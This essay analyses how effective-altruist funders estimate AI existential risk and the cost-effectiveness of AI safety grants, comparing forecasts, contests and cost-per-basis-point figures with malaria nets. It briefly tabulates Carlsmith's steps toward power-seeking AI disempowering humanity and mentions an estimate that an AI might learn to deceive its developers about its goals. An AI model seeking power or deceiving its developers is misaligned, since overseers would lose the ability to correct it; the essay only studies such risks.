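Redirecting money when the risk falls is weaker evidence against Pascalian reasoning than withdrawing it would be. Suppose AI grants are worth 5 units per dollar and grants to prevent engineered pandemics are worth 2. If the risk from AI falls to a fifth of its previous level, AI grants are worth 1 unit, and the fund should move its money to pandemics. But the value of either kind of grant could still come almost entirely from multiplying the number of future people by a minute chance of saving them. One commenter who worked on AI policy expected a fall from 15% to 7% to change how much the fund spent on AI, but doubted that it would stop spending.

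The contest also left out the number that critics care about most, a grant's chance of making the difference. Nobody could win one of the large prizes by arguing that AI grants achieve too little. A critic who accepted the fund's 15% probability of catastrophe but thought each grant had a one in a billion chance of helping had no claim to half a million dollars. Another commenter pointed out that cutting the 15% to 1.5% would affect the value of AI grants as much as a tenfold rise in the estimated cost of solving the problem, and he thought the fund's cost estimate would be much easier to change. Beckstead replied that the fund had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge relatively cleanly, which is a reasonable way to run a first contest.

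It is also uncertain whether the fund would have acted on the probabilities. They were Beckstead's own betting odds, and he did not control the fund alone. One commenter found it odd to offer so much money for changing a single person's mind. The fund collapsed before anyone reached a threshold, so it never had to choose between its stated rule and its existing grantees. Still, a public promise of $1.5 million is a stronger commitment than a general assurance of open-mindedness, and it named the probabilities at which outsiders could have asked what the fund had changed.

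Beckstead set the thresholds far apart because large changes in probability have clearer consequences. A reader's calculation supports this. Suppose a funder splits its money between preparing for early AGI and preparing for late AGI, and returns diminish so that the best split matches the two probabilities. A shift of one percentage point in the probabilities then moves 1% of the money to a use that is about 1% better. A shift of ten points moves 10% of the money to a use that is about 10% better, so it is worth a hundred times as much.

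### Open Philanthropy's contest

Eleven days after the Future Fund's team resigned, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a replacement contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) launched it the following March, with $225,000 in prizes split between six essays. Entrants had to address the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

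The new contest had no numerical thresholds. An anonymous panel of staff gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts. The contest therefore shows less than the Future Fund's prize about what would have changed the funder's spending. However, Open Philanthropy (2023) published the range of the judges' probabilities, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe.

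For AGI by 2043, the judges' lowest and highest estimates matched the Future Fund's two thresholds exactly. For catastrophe, their estimates were further apart than its thresholds of 7% and 35%, so colleagues at one funder disagreed by more than the Future Fund had said would significantly alter its thinking. Some of the judges worked on global health and may have had no say over AI grants. But if the AI budget had depended closely on the probability of catastrophe, the funder's choice of whose estimate to use would have mattered a great deal.

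Schukraft said in a discussion of the contest that the funder had considered outside judges but decided against them. The essays were meant to change the funder's own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent.

The contest drew 135 entries, and the two first prizes went to an essay on financial markets and one on evolution (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). In the markets essay, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued that people who expect AI to make them rich or kill them within a few decades have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Rates showed no sign of this, which suggested that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. One commenter, who had written a rebuttal, thought the essay established only that interest rates did not reflect the possibility, which leaves open whether investors are right.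 Another winner estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default learn to deceive its developers about its goals.

The winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, and some readers took this as a sign that the funder was becoming less worried. Replying under Open Philanthropy's announcement, Schukraft said that its staff had no single view and that even the judges' views had not moved "a ton". He explained that sceptical winners were to be expected because the contest had looked for the best challenges. He announced no change in funding.

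This could have happened because the judges weighed the arguments and found them unconvincing, or because no argument could have moved them. The test would have been clearer if the funder had said beforehand what it would do at a probability of 1% or 50%.

Open Philanthropy also gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review a report by its own analyst Joe Carlsmith, which Beckstead had drawn on for his 15%. Carlsmith had broken the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

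| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
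| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith that people would build dangerous AI, but much less worried that it would defeat them. Multiplying their six median forecasts for the individual steps gives only 0.2%, which need not match their median overall forecast. They also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. That is below the Future Fund's lower threshold of 7%, so an essay that persuaded Beckstead of their view would have won $500,000. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards their view.

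### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Schukraft also announced a $75,000 award, separate from the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which he called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

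The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute scored them with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other forecasters will say.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 2.13% and 12%. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, and experts put it at 6%. Both are below the Future Fund's lower threshold of 7%, but the survey covered only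 extinction, while Beckstead's question also included futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential.

It matters which group is right. The next table applies each estimate to the invented grant, which costs $1 million, removes one part in 100,000 of the risk, and must save 500 lives to meet the bar.

| Source of the estimate | Probability of catastrophe | Expected lives, people alive now or soon | Expected lives, future included |
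|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead's figures, by 2070 | 5.8% | 4,640 | about 2.9 million |
| Tournament's AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 2,400 | about 1.5 million |
| The prize's lower thresholds, by 2070 | 1.4% | 1,120 | about 700,000 |
| Tournament's superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 304 | about 190,000 |

The grant passes the present-people test if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.625%. It therefore passes on the experts' estimate and fails on the superforecasters', whereas with future people included it passes easily on either. A funder who cares only about people alive now or soon has a reason to study these forecasts closely before giving any money to AI safety. A longtermist could ignore them, except when comparing AI with other threats to humanity's survival. (The table is generous to Beckstead's estimate, since it treats every catastrophe as killing everyone.)

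The forecasters' own spending preferences fit this pattern. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, and again when asked to divide the time of 100 new researchers. When the institute asked them to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were already spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first and AI second. So people who thought AI very unlikely to cause extinction still favoured spending additional money on AI risk, perhaps because others were spending so little on it. But the money in these questions could go only to catastrophic or existential risks, so the answers do not show that a superforecaster would choose AI safety over malaria nets.

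### Whether later forecasts crossed the 45% threshold

Some forecasts of AGI exceeded the Future Fund's upper threshold when it announced the prize or within weeks afterward. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, another write-up of the tournament, lists a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus at the end of October 2022. Cotra gave the same odds that year for transformative AI. Both forecasts imply at least a 50% chance by 2043. To win the prize, though, an entrant had to convince Beckstead, who knew Cotra's work and cited it in the announcement.

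The tournament's superforecasters were far below the threshold. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 on a definition that closely followed the Future Fund's. In May 2023, the superforecasters Good Judgment recruited gave 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Beckstead's figure for 2100 was also 60%.

By 2026 opinion had shifted, but not uniformly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, the median date was 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' probability for 2043 would still be below 45%.

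The answers depend heavily on what counts as AGI. The 2026 panel's demanding standard required AI to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Open Philanthropy's contest required AI that people could quickly train to do nearly all economically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. When the tournament's superforecasters considered a definition based on economic growth, with world output rising by more than 15% in a year, their probability for 2070 fell from 13% to 3.8%. Yet they gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The probability of AGI could therefore pass 45% decades later on one definition than on another.

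Earlier dates for AGI also have only a modest effect on the case for a grant. On Beckstead's figures, certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise the overall probability of catastrophe from 5.8% to 15%, making a grant about 2.6 times as valuable. That could change a close decision, but it would raise a one in a million chance of preventing catastrophe to only about 2.6 in a million. Disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives has a larger effect, since the judges in Open Philanthropy's contest differed tenfold on that question.

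Funders have said less about the probability of catastrophe than forecasters have about AI timelines. Coefficient Giving's current policy refers to "low-probability" events, a term that could describe either Carlsmith's 5% estimate or the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Doubts about the numbers

Some sceptics think these probabilities are much too high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) report that neither side in the tournament changed its views much over four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by events. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

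People who did better at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict other forecasters' answers, also tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

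Experts had also criticised the reports behind the Future Fund's views before the prize existed. A commenter on the announcement collected reviews of two reports by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, one on when AGI might arrive and one on whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of such growth at "like 0% low", and another economist, Ben Jones, thought it very unlikely. The commenter asked why experts should bother to enter the contest if reviews like these had made no difference. Davidson replied that the reviews were more favourable than the quotations implied. He thought they had helped him move from worrying he had missed something important to understanding why some experts disagreed.

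A more basic objection is that the numbers mean very little. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Strasser, reviewing the report on AGI's arrival, wrote that giving a probability to a decimal place hid how vague the question and the inputs were. They thought a wider range was appropriate, and that the evidence might not justify any precise probability. Beckstead's defence was that his figures were betting odds, not statistical estimates. The 15% is then meaningful as a description of his attitude, and a funder has to act on some attitude. But it gives other people little reason to share that attitude, particularly as no one could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

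A longtermist can worry much less about bad probability estimates than a funder who counts only people alive now or soon, which is one reason critics are suspicious. Suppose a funder can say only that the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 30%. The invented grant then saves between 80 and 24,000 people alive now or soon, which ranges from well below the bar to nearly fifty times above it. If future people are included, the grant clears the bar at both ends of the range.

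The low estimates may be unreliable too. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with results on 38 questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

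This weakens the sceptics' case to the extent that it depends on slow AI progress. It does not show that the experts are right about extinction, since AI can improve faster than expected without causing extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and views on existential risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by then at one in a million and its AI experts put it at one in 5,000, so if humanity survives until 2030, that will give almost no reason to trust one group over the other.

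## Estimates of how much existential risk a grant removes

Even if everybody agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe, a funder would still have to estimate how much of that risk a grant removes. People usually express this estimate as the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, and their guesses range from $1 million to $20 billion. Whether AI safety grants can be as cost-effective as malaria nets without counting future generations depends on where in that range the true cost falls.

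### Building an estimate

An estimate for a single grant can come from multiplying three numbers:

Chance of making the difference = size of the risk × share of it the field could remove × the grant's share of the field's effect

Suppose the existential risk from AI is 10%, the AI safety field as a whole could remove a tenth of that risk, and the hypothetical $1 million grant accounts for one ten-thousandth of what the field achieves. The grant would then reduce the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in a million. A hundred such grants would cost $100 million and together reduce it by one basis point (0.01 percentage points).

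The size of the risk comes from forecasts, and Beckstead's overall figure of 5.8% is about 15 times the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%. The share of the risk that a field could remove is harder to estimate. In 2021, one person imagined that the roughly one hundred people researching existential risk had vanished, along with everything they had produced, and expected to be at least twice as worried about AI. By this estimate, if the risk is 10% with those researchers, it would be at least 20% without them, so they have already removed at least 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points. The same person asked how many of the researchers would have done the work without the movement's money, but did not answer the question.

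How much risk a grant removes depends on how quickly returns diminish. Another commenter expected the next $10 billion to reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, or $100 million per basis point. They expected the following $90 billion to reduce it by perhaps less than 0.1 percentage points per $10 billion, or more than $1 billion per basis point. The commenter also expected others to spend about $100 billion over the coming century anyway. If so, a donor's grant adds to that larger total, and $100 million may be too low an estimate of the cost per basis point.

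Errors in the three numbers multiply, so if each is three times too high, the product is 27 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, but if each number is typically off by a factor of three, the product is still typically off by a factor of nearly seven.

Calculations for global health grants have the same problem, but there the funder has published its ranges. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives a plausible range for most of the guesses behind the lead scanner grant, which had an estimated return of around 6,500. Staff guessed that paint caused 5% of the lead burden in poorer countries, but thought it could be as much as 20%. They gave the scanner's development 10% of the credit for its effects, with a range of 5% to 20%, and gave the rest to regulators and campaigners.

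Moving any one guess to the pessimistic end of its range leaves the return above the funder's bar of 2,000. Moving two of them can be enough to sink the grant. If half as many countries adopt the scanner and its development deserves half the credit, the return falls to about 1,600. With all the guesses at their pessimistic ends it is about 650, and with all of them at their optimistic ends it is about 260,000. (These two figures leave the assumed split between licensed and unlicensed paint makers unchanged.)

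Staff also revised their guesses about another grant, for a trial of a cholesterol drug as a tuberculosis treatment. A little over a year later, they thought they should have estimated a 30% chance of success instead of 40%, and that the grant would speed up the drug's adoption by three years instead of one. They could learn from events such as a trial's results or regulators' decisions on whether to adopt a scanner, but no similar event shows what share of risk an AI safety grant removed.

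### What Zhang would pay

The figure of $100 million per basis point comes from an online discussion. In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, asked how much the movement should be willing to pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. He offered some "very fragile thoughts" of his own:

- At about $100 million, he was comfortable funding projects if the estimates of their effect were resilient.
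- At about $300 million, he leaned towards funding urgent projects and wanted more research on the others.
- At about $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding, but thought research and seed money worthwhile.
- Far above $10 billion, he was against funding.

When a reader asked how he got these numbers, Zhang said he knew of at least one project that people had recently gone from rejecting to accepting, without any important new information that he was aware of. He worked backwards from that project to a price, then raised it to allow for his own possible optimism about the project and the prospect of more funding. He declined to identify the project, so nobody else can check the calculation.

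A friend of Zhang's had used a different method, dividing all the movement's money by the remaining existential risk and then adjusting for diminishing returns. Two figures from the discussion, $50 billion in funds and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century, give an average of $30 million per basis point before that adjustment. The friend's own figures were similar to Zhang's or slightly lower, and a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund informally gave Zhang similar numbers. Another respondent's "very rough gut estimate" was $1 billion, but this person thought existing projects were definitely better value than that and doubted they could expand much without losing the advantage.

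In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his estimates were off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and that he now saw more reasons to think reducing existential risk was expensive than cheap. He also worried about information cascades, in which people defer to a number because others have deferred to it. The worry had some basis. SoGive, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, reprinted the warning in its own analysis but also used his figures, along with other people's replies, to set a tentative standard of its own.

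A reader asked Zhang whether he would also pay $100,000 to reduce existential risk by 0.00001 percentage points (one in ten million), which is the same price of $100 million per basis point. This question is very close to the dispute about Pascalian reasoning. Zhang said yes, but added that the word "resilient" was "doing a lot of the work" and that he did not know how anyone could get robust estimates that low. Finding, assessing and overseeing projects this small also takes staff time.

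Zhang's best example was an asteroid project. If the risk from asteroids this century is one in a million, as Ord estimates, and $100,000 would remove a tenth of it with little oversight and negligible chance of harm, Zhang would consider it "a pretty good deal". He therefore accepted small chances in themselves, but doubted that anyone could know a chance was one in ten million rather than one in ten billion. The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate than most because astronomers can count them.

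### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Zhang's figures describe what he would pay for a basis point, which is different from what a basis point is worth and from what a grant achieves. In work that SoGive commissioned, Sempere used headphones to illustrate the difference between what something is worth and what someone would pay for it. He estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but he would not pay $6,000 because excellent ones cost less than $500. He suspected that confusing the two had inflated valuations of longtermist projects.

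The value of removing a basis point of existential risk has hardly any upper limit. SoGive was willing to pay £5,000 to save a life through ordinary charities. At that rate, a basis point is worth £4 billion if only the 8 billion people alive today count. It is worth £2.5 × 10^55 using SoGive's highest estimate of the number of beings that extinction might prevent from existing, 5 × 10^55, which is far more than all the money in the world (between £10^13 and £10^14).

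In Zhang's discussion, Sempere had shown how much the answer depends on discounting. He took a steady population of 10 billion, valued each person's year at $10,000, and discounted each year's value by 3% relative to the one before. The whole future is then worth

10 billion × $10,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $3,300 trillion

and one ten-thousandth of it is worth about $330 billion. Cutting the discount rate to 0.01% raises that to $100 trillion. Sempere regarded a steady population as a lower bound on the value of the future, while another respondent thought it too unrealistic for the model to be much help.

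A funder with a fixed endowment cannot set the price it pays for risk reduction in proportion to these numbers. Another participant argued that such a funder might do best to spend 3% to 5% of its money each year, and that adding the entire galaxy to the value of the future would not change that rate. The price it should pay depends on what else the same money could buy. Overestimating the value of the future therefore doesn't distort its spending, but only if it has already decided to spend the whole endowment on existential risk. If a funder is choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, the assumed value of the future can still determine its choice.

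Several people have tried to estimate how much existential risk money could remove, and SoGive collected their answers. Simon Skade put existential risk over the next century at 10% if the movement kept all of its $50 billion, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion and 17% if it lost everything. By these estimates, the marginal $2 billion reduces risk by 13 basis points at a cost of about $154 million each, while the whole $50 billion reduces it by 700 at an average of about $71 million each. The marginal dollar therefore removes about half as much risk as the average dollar.

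William Kiely openly worked backwards from the expectation of Ben Todd, of 80,000 Hours, that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants. He assumed that this advantage came entirely from saving people alive when an extinction occurred, and that a good health charity saved a life for $4,250. This gave him $34 million to $340 million per basis point of existential risk removed. He called this "a wrong method", because the assumption already contained the answer. Citing his result as evidence that AI grants beat health grants would therefore be circular.

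The wording of the question also affected the estimates. Zach Stein-Perlman first asked himself how much well-directed funding he could comfortably say would reduce existential risk by one basis point, and settled on $50 million. He then asked whether he would take $100 million away from longtermist organisations in exchange for a one-basis-point reduction, and decided he absolutely would not. He lowered his estimate for well-directed funding to $25 million.

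The answers on SoGive's list ran from $25 million to $3,800 trillion per basis point. SoGive took the medians of the low and high answers, $100 million and $5.17 billion, as a reasonable range. It used the central median of $1 billion, or £750 million, as a tentative standard for longtermist charities. But the list mixed Skade's estimate of what money buys with Sempere's estimates of what the future is worth, which account for the largest figures. The medians could have been quite different if the list had included only one kind of answer. SoGive said that its figures were not robust enough for the most important decisions.

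### The last dollar

Open Philanthropy had its own project to estimate the value of longtermist spending. A funder that intends to spend all its money will eventually make its least valuable grant, with its "last dollar". It should fund any opportunity better than that grant now and hold off on anything worse. Knowing what the last dollar would achieve would therefore give staff a bar for every earlier grant.

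In January 2021 Cotra told Wiblin and Harris that the estimate for longtermist work was roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point (one ten-thousandth of a world). The figure was scaled up from a calculation about spending billions of dollars for "some small fraction of the world saved". She thought the price quite good in the scheme of things, since it was less than two years of the world's economic output, as if everybody on Earth worked on the problem for 18 months.

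The figure applied only to research and development to speed up responses to new pathogens. Cotra said the team had aimed to be conservative, and that work on AI risk looked more cost-effective at the time. The $20 billion figure therefore set a lower bound on what longtermist money could achieve. It was not an estimate for a typical grant or a price Open Philanthropy had agreed to pay for AI safety.

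Zhang was still confused by the figure of $20 billion per basis point, which was 200 times his own and seemed far from what Open Philanthropy's spending implied. He also asked why anyone would want a lower bound on the value of the last dollar, when a funder could use a tight upper bound to identify projects it should definitely support. One reply was that a lower bound still helps in choosing between causes. If longtermist projects can absorb billions of dollars at $20 billion per basis point or better, and that beats global health, the funder need not worry about running out of good longtermist projects. Whether it does beat global health depends on how much weight future people are given.

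### An estimate for AI safety research

For SoGive, Sempere built a model of technical AI safety research, such as training talented doctoral students. He estimated what the whole AI safety community had achieved, then worked out a new entrant's share from the community's size. He did not start from a single researcher because that would have meant multiplying the chance that their research agenda was sound by the chance that it would avert a catastrophe, giving a number too small to grasp. The estimated cost was between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $26.7 million.

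The average cost in the same model was about $94 billion, some 3,500 times the median. But a funder that maximises expected value should use the average effect per dollar, not the average cost, and the two can give very different results. Suppose removing a basis point of risk is equally likely to cost $1 million or $1 billion. The average cost is about $500 million. But $1 million would remove a whole basis point in the first case and a thousandth of one in the second. That averages about half a basis point, or about $2 million per basis point.

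In Sempere's model, $1 million removed 0.136 basis points of existential risk on average, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The median effect was only 0.037 basis points, so the more optimistic half of the possibilities must supply at least 86% of the average. This somewhat resembles the mugger's argument, since ordinary cases matter less as the best case improves. But the optimistic half has a probability of one in two, far higher than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. Even the median effect implies about $27 million per basis point, which is well below Zhang's price.

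A larger problem is that the model counts only the good the field does. Sempere acknowledged that the AI safety community might have made things worse, for example by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. He noted that people from the closely connected rationality community were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a grant had a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected effect would be a fifth that of a grant certain to help, so each basis point would cost five times as much. If the two chances were equal, the expected reduction would be zero and the grant would not be worth funding for this purpose at any price.

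The most optimistic figure came from a commenter on SoGive's analysis, who thought efforts to slow AI development could easily reduce existential risk by one basis point for every $1 million spent. The commenter gave examples of such work but no calculation.

### From basis points to lives

At any of these prices, the chance that a $1 million grant makes the difference is $1 million divided by the price, times one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, a basis point is worth 800,000 expected lives, so the cost per expected life is the price divided by 800,000. The table includes Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound of a one in 100,000 chance for $1 billion of AI spending, which is $10 billion per basis point.

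| Source of the figure | Cost per basis point | Chance that $1 million makes the difference | Cost per expected life, people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter, on slowing AI | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1.25 |
| Sempere's median for AI safety research | $26.7 million | about 1 in 270,000 | $33 |
| Zhang's willingness to pay | $100 million | 1 in 1 million | $125 |
| Skade's estimate | $154 million | about 1 in 1.5 million | $193 |
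| Another respondent's guess, and SoGive's standard | $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | $1,250 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound | $10 billion | 1 in 100 million | $12,500 |
| Cotra's floor, for pandemic research | $20 billion | 1 in 200 million | $25,000 |

Participants in these discussions put the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities at about $4,250 to $5,000. At $5,000 per life, a grant to reduce existential risk breaks even with those charities at $4 billion per basis point. A grant that reduced risk at Zhang's price would save lives for about a fortieth of the charities' cost, without counting future people. At $1 billion per basis point, it would save four times as many lives per dollar as the charities. The bar used for the invented grant, 500 lives per $1 million, is stricter and corresponds to $1.6 billion per basis point.

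Zhang calculated that, with Cotra's figure, the same comparison favours the malaria nets by five to one. He said he would probably still choose the longtermist project because he took longtermism seriously, but that this was "a values claim, not an empirical one". He added that the two options might be within the same order of magnitude, and that extinction would also kill older and perhaps happier people, so the case was not clear-cut.

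Counting a few future generations would close the gap. If five generations of 8 billion people count equally, starting with the present one, the cost at $20 billion per basis point falls from $25,000 to $5,000 per life. In a similar calculation, a commenter supposed that $100 billion removed 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk and counted seven generations, which gave about $1,780 per life, compared with roughly $4,500 for a programme of preventive malaria drugs. The commenter considered the two figures much the same because the first was so uncertain. A grant at Cotra's price has only a one in 200 million chance of making the difference and fails the test if only present people count, but a funder could justify it without counting trillions of future people.

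A vast future also requires humanity to survive later dangers. SoGive, following the philosopher David Thorstad, calculated that the risk per century would have to fall from one in six to about 11 in 10,000 for humanity to have even a one in 10,000 chance of lasting another 800,000 years. If the risk stayed at one in six, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries after surviving this one.

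Extinction risk also affects the malaria side of the comparison. Another comment on SoGive's analysis pointed out that if extinction were five years away, saving a life would add five years instead of about 40, so the nets would have to cost an eighth as much to be equally cost-effective. That assumes extinction is certain. With a 10% chance of extinction in five years, saving a life would still add an average of 36.5 years.

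### Checks that do not need a trial

A funder cannot run a trial to find out which row of the table is right. That would take many copies of the world, with the grant made in some and withheld in others. Detecting a fall in risk from 10% to 9.99% by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding the effect and a 5% false-positive rate) would take about 140 million worlds in each group. Detecting the one-in-a-million reduction from a single grant would take over a trillion in each.

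Sempere reviewed ten possible methods. He ruled out trials for this reason and thought natural experiments unlikely, although a training programme could compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed. He preferred to estimate intermediate results, such as the amount of good research a project produces, and combine them with rough thresholds. He gave direct estimates of risk reduction only a "maybe", because they might teach an evaluator something but "you yourself might not trust the estimates". He recommended expert intuition in moderation and advised against scoring projects on checklists, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good.

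He also rejected the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark, partly because its managers tended to spend only about an hour on each grant. This weakens some of the apparent agreement around $100 million, because Zhang had reported a similar figure from one of the fund's grantmakers.

Sempere thought funders should be eager to pay for a project that costs less than about $5.4 million per basis point of existential risk removed. He estimated that at that price, the people trying to reduce existential risk could eliminate it with the money they had. His upper limit was about $3 billion per basis point, within a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He based it on the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, which would employ 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. He wrote that a project that costs more than that may be grossly inefficient or a case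 of being "Pascal mugged".

A $1 million grant exactly at that limit has a one in 30 million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. Sempere's rule still has an advantage over ignoring probabilities below one in 30 million. Because it limits the price of reducing risk, not the probability, it gives the same answer for one $1 million grant as for ten $100,000 grants to do the same work. Greaves and MacAskill's $10 billion and Cotra's $20 billion are both above his central figure, though they fall within his range and were meant to be conservative. He admitted that a limit for the whole of civilisation does not strictly bind a small donor, who may value the future much more, but he expected reasonable projects to meet it anyway.

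SoGive also concluded that nobody has a clearly reliable way of estimating how much risk a single project has removed. To avoid false precision, it proposed applying its standard to whole categories, such as AI projects in Europe. It also proposed surveying funders, charities and experts, though it expected charities' estimates of their own effects to be biased. A survey would at least show how far experts disagree, but many of the people best placed to answer it would have salaries that depend on the grants. Judging whole categories could show a funder that AI safety research is good value on average, but not which grants within it have a negligible chance of helping.

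### Ranking grants instead

Open Philanthropy did not use these estimates when it had to raise its bar for longtermist grants after FTX collapsed and shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell. In Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, from January 2023, Karnofsky wrote that the ideal would be the last-dollar approach, which estimates each grant's value per dollar, perhaps approximated by how much it reduces the probability of existential catastrophe, and compares it with the worst grant the funder would ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but the attempts had not produced recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to act on when informal methods gave a different answer. He did not think the approach hopeless, but he thought that doing it well would take far more time than anyone had yet spent on it.

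Staff instead ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They used intuition, along with rough estimates of impact where they had them. Karnofsky merged the teams' lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders. Staff then estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years, and set the funding bar at a level they could afford. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and said he could give little public detail about the bar, because staff defined it by comparison with particular past grants.

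A ranking like this doesn't require an estimate of dollars per basis point. If every grant were a thousand times less likely to prevent a catastrophe than staff believed, the ranking would be the same. Staff would make the same grants with the same budget, even if saving people alive today were no longer enough to justify them.

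## Models that ignore the far future or penalise risk

Several researchers outside the funders have built models to test whether work on existential risk is worth funding under stricter assumptions. Some leave out the far future, much as the present-people test does. Others include it but penalise long odds, which is a milder version of the threshold test.

### Counting only the next few generations

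In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, modelled what she called the "common sense case" for reducing existential risk. Her model counts only people who live during the next 120 to 180 years, weights them equally, and assumes that population and quality of life stay close to today's levels or rise slightly.

Duffy described a $100 million project with four numbers: the chance that it changes the risk at all, the chance that any change is for the better, the size of a harmful change compared with a helpful one, and the basis points that a success removes per $1 billion. She combined these into twelve scenarios. In scenario 1, the project has a 20% chance of any effect and a 55% chance that the effect is good. If a success removes 2 basis points per $1 billion and a backfire adds 0.8 (both within her ranges), the expected reduction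 is

0.2 × (0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 0.8) ≈ 0.15 basis points per $1 billion

Scenario 4 keeps the same range for a success but raises both chances to 90% and makes backfires smaller. Scenario 7 also makes successes larger. In scenario 9, success is unlikely but would remove 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion.

| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected basis points removed per $1 billion | Healthy years per $1,000 |
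|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.15 | 13 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 |
| Scenario 9 | 20% | 55% | 6.9 | 806 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | | | | 19.1 |

The malaria figure almost equals Coefficient Giving's bar of 20 healthy years per $1,000, so a project that is more cost-effective than malaria nets also roughly meets that bar. Duffy's inputs were so rough that she treated two causes as competitive unless one was at least ten times as good as the other. An existential risk project is ten times as good as the nets if it reduces the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion.

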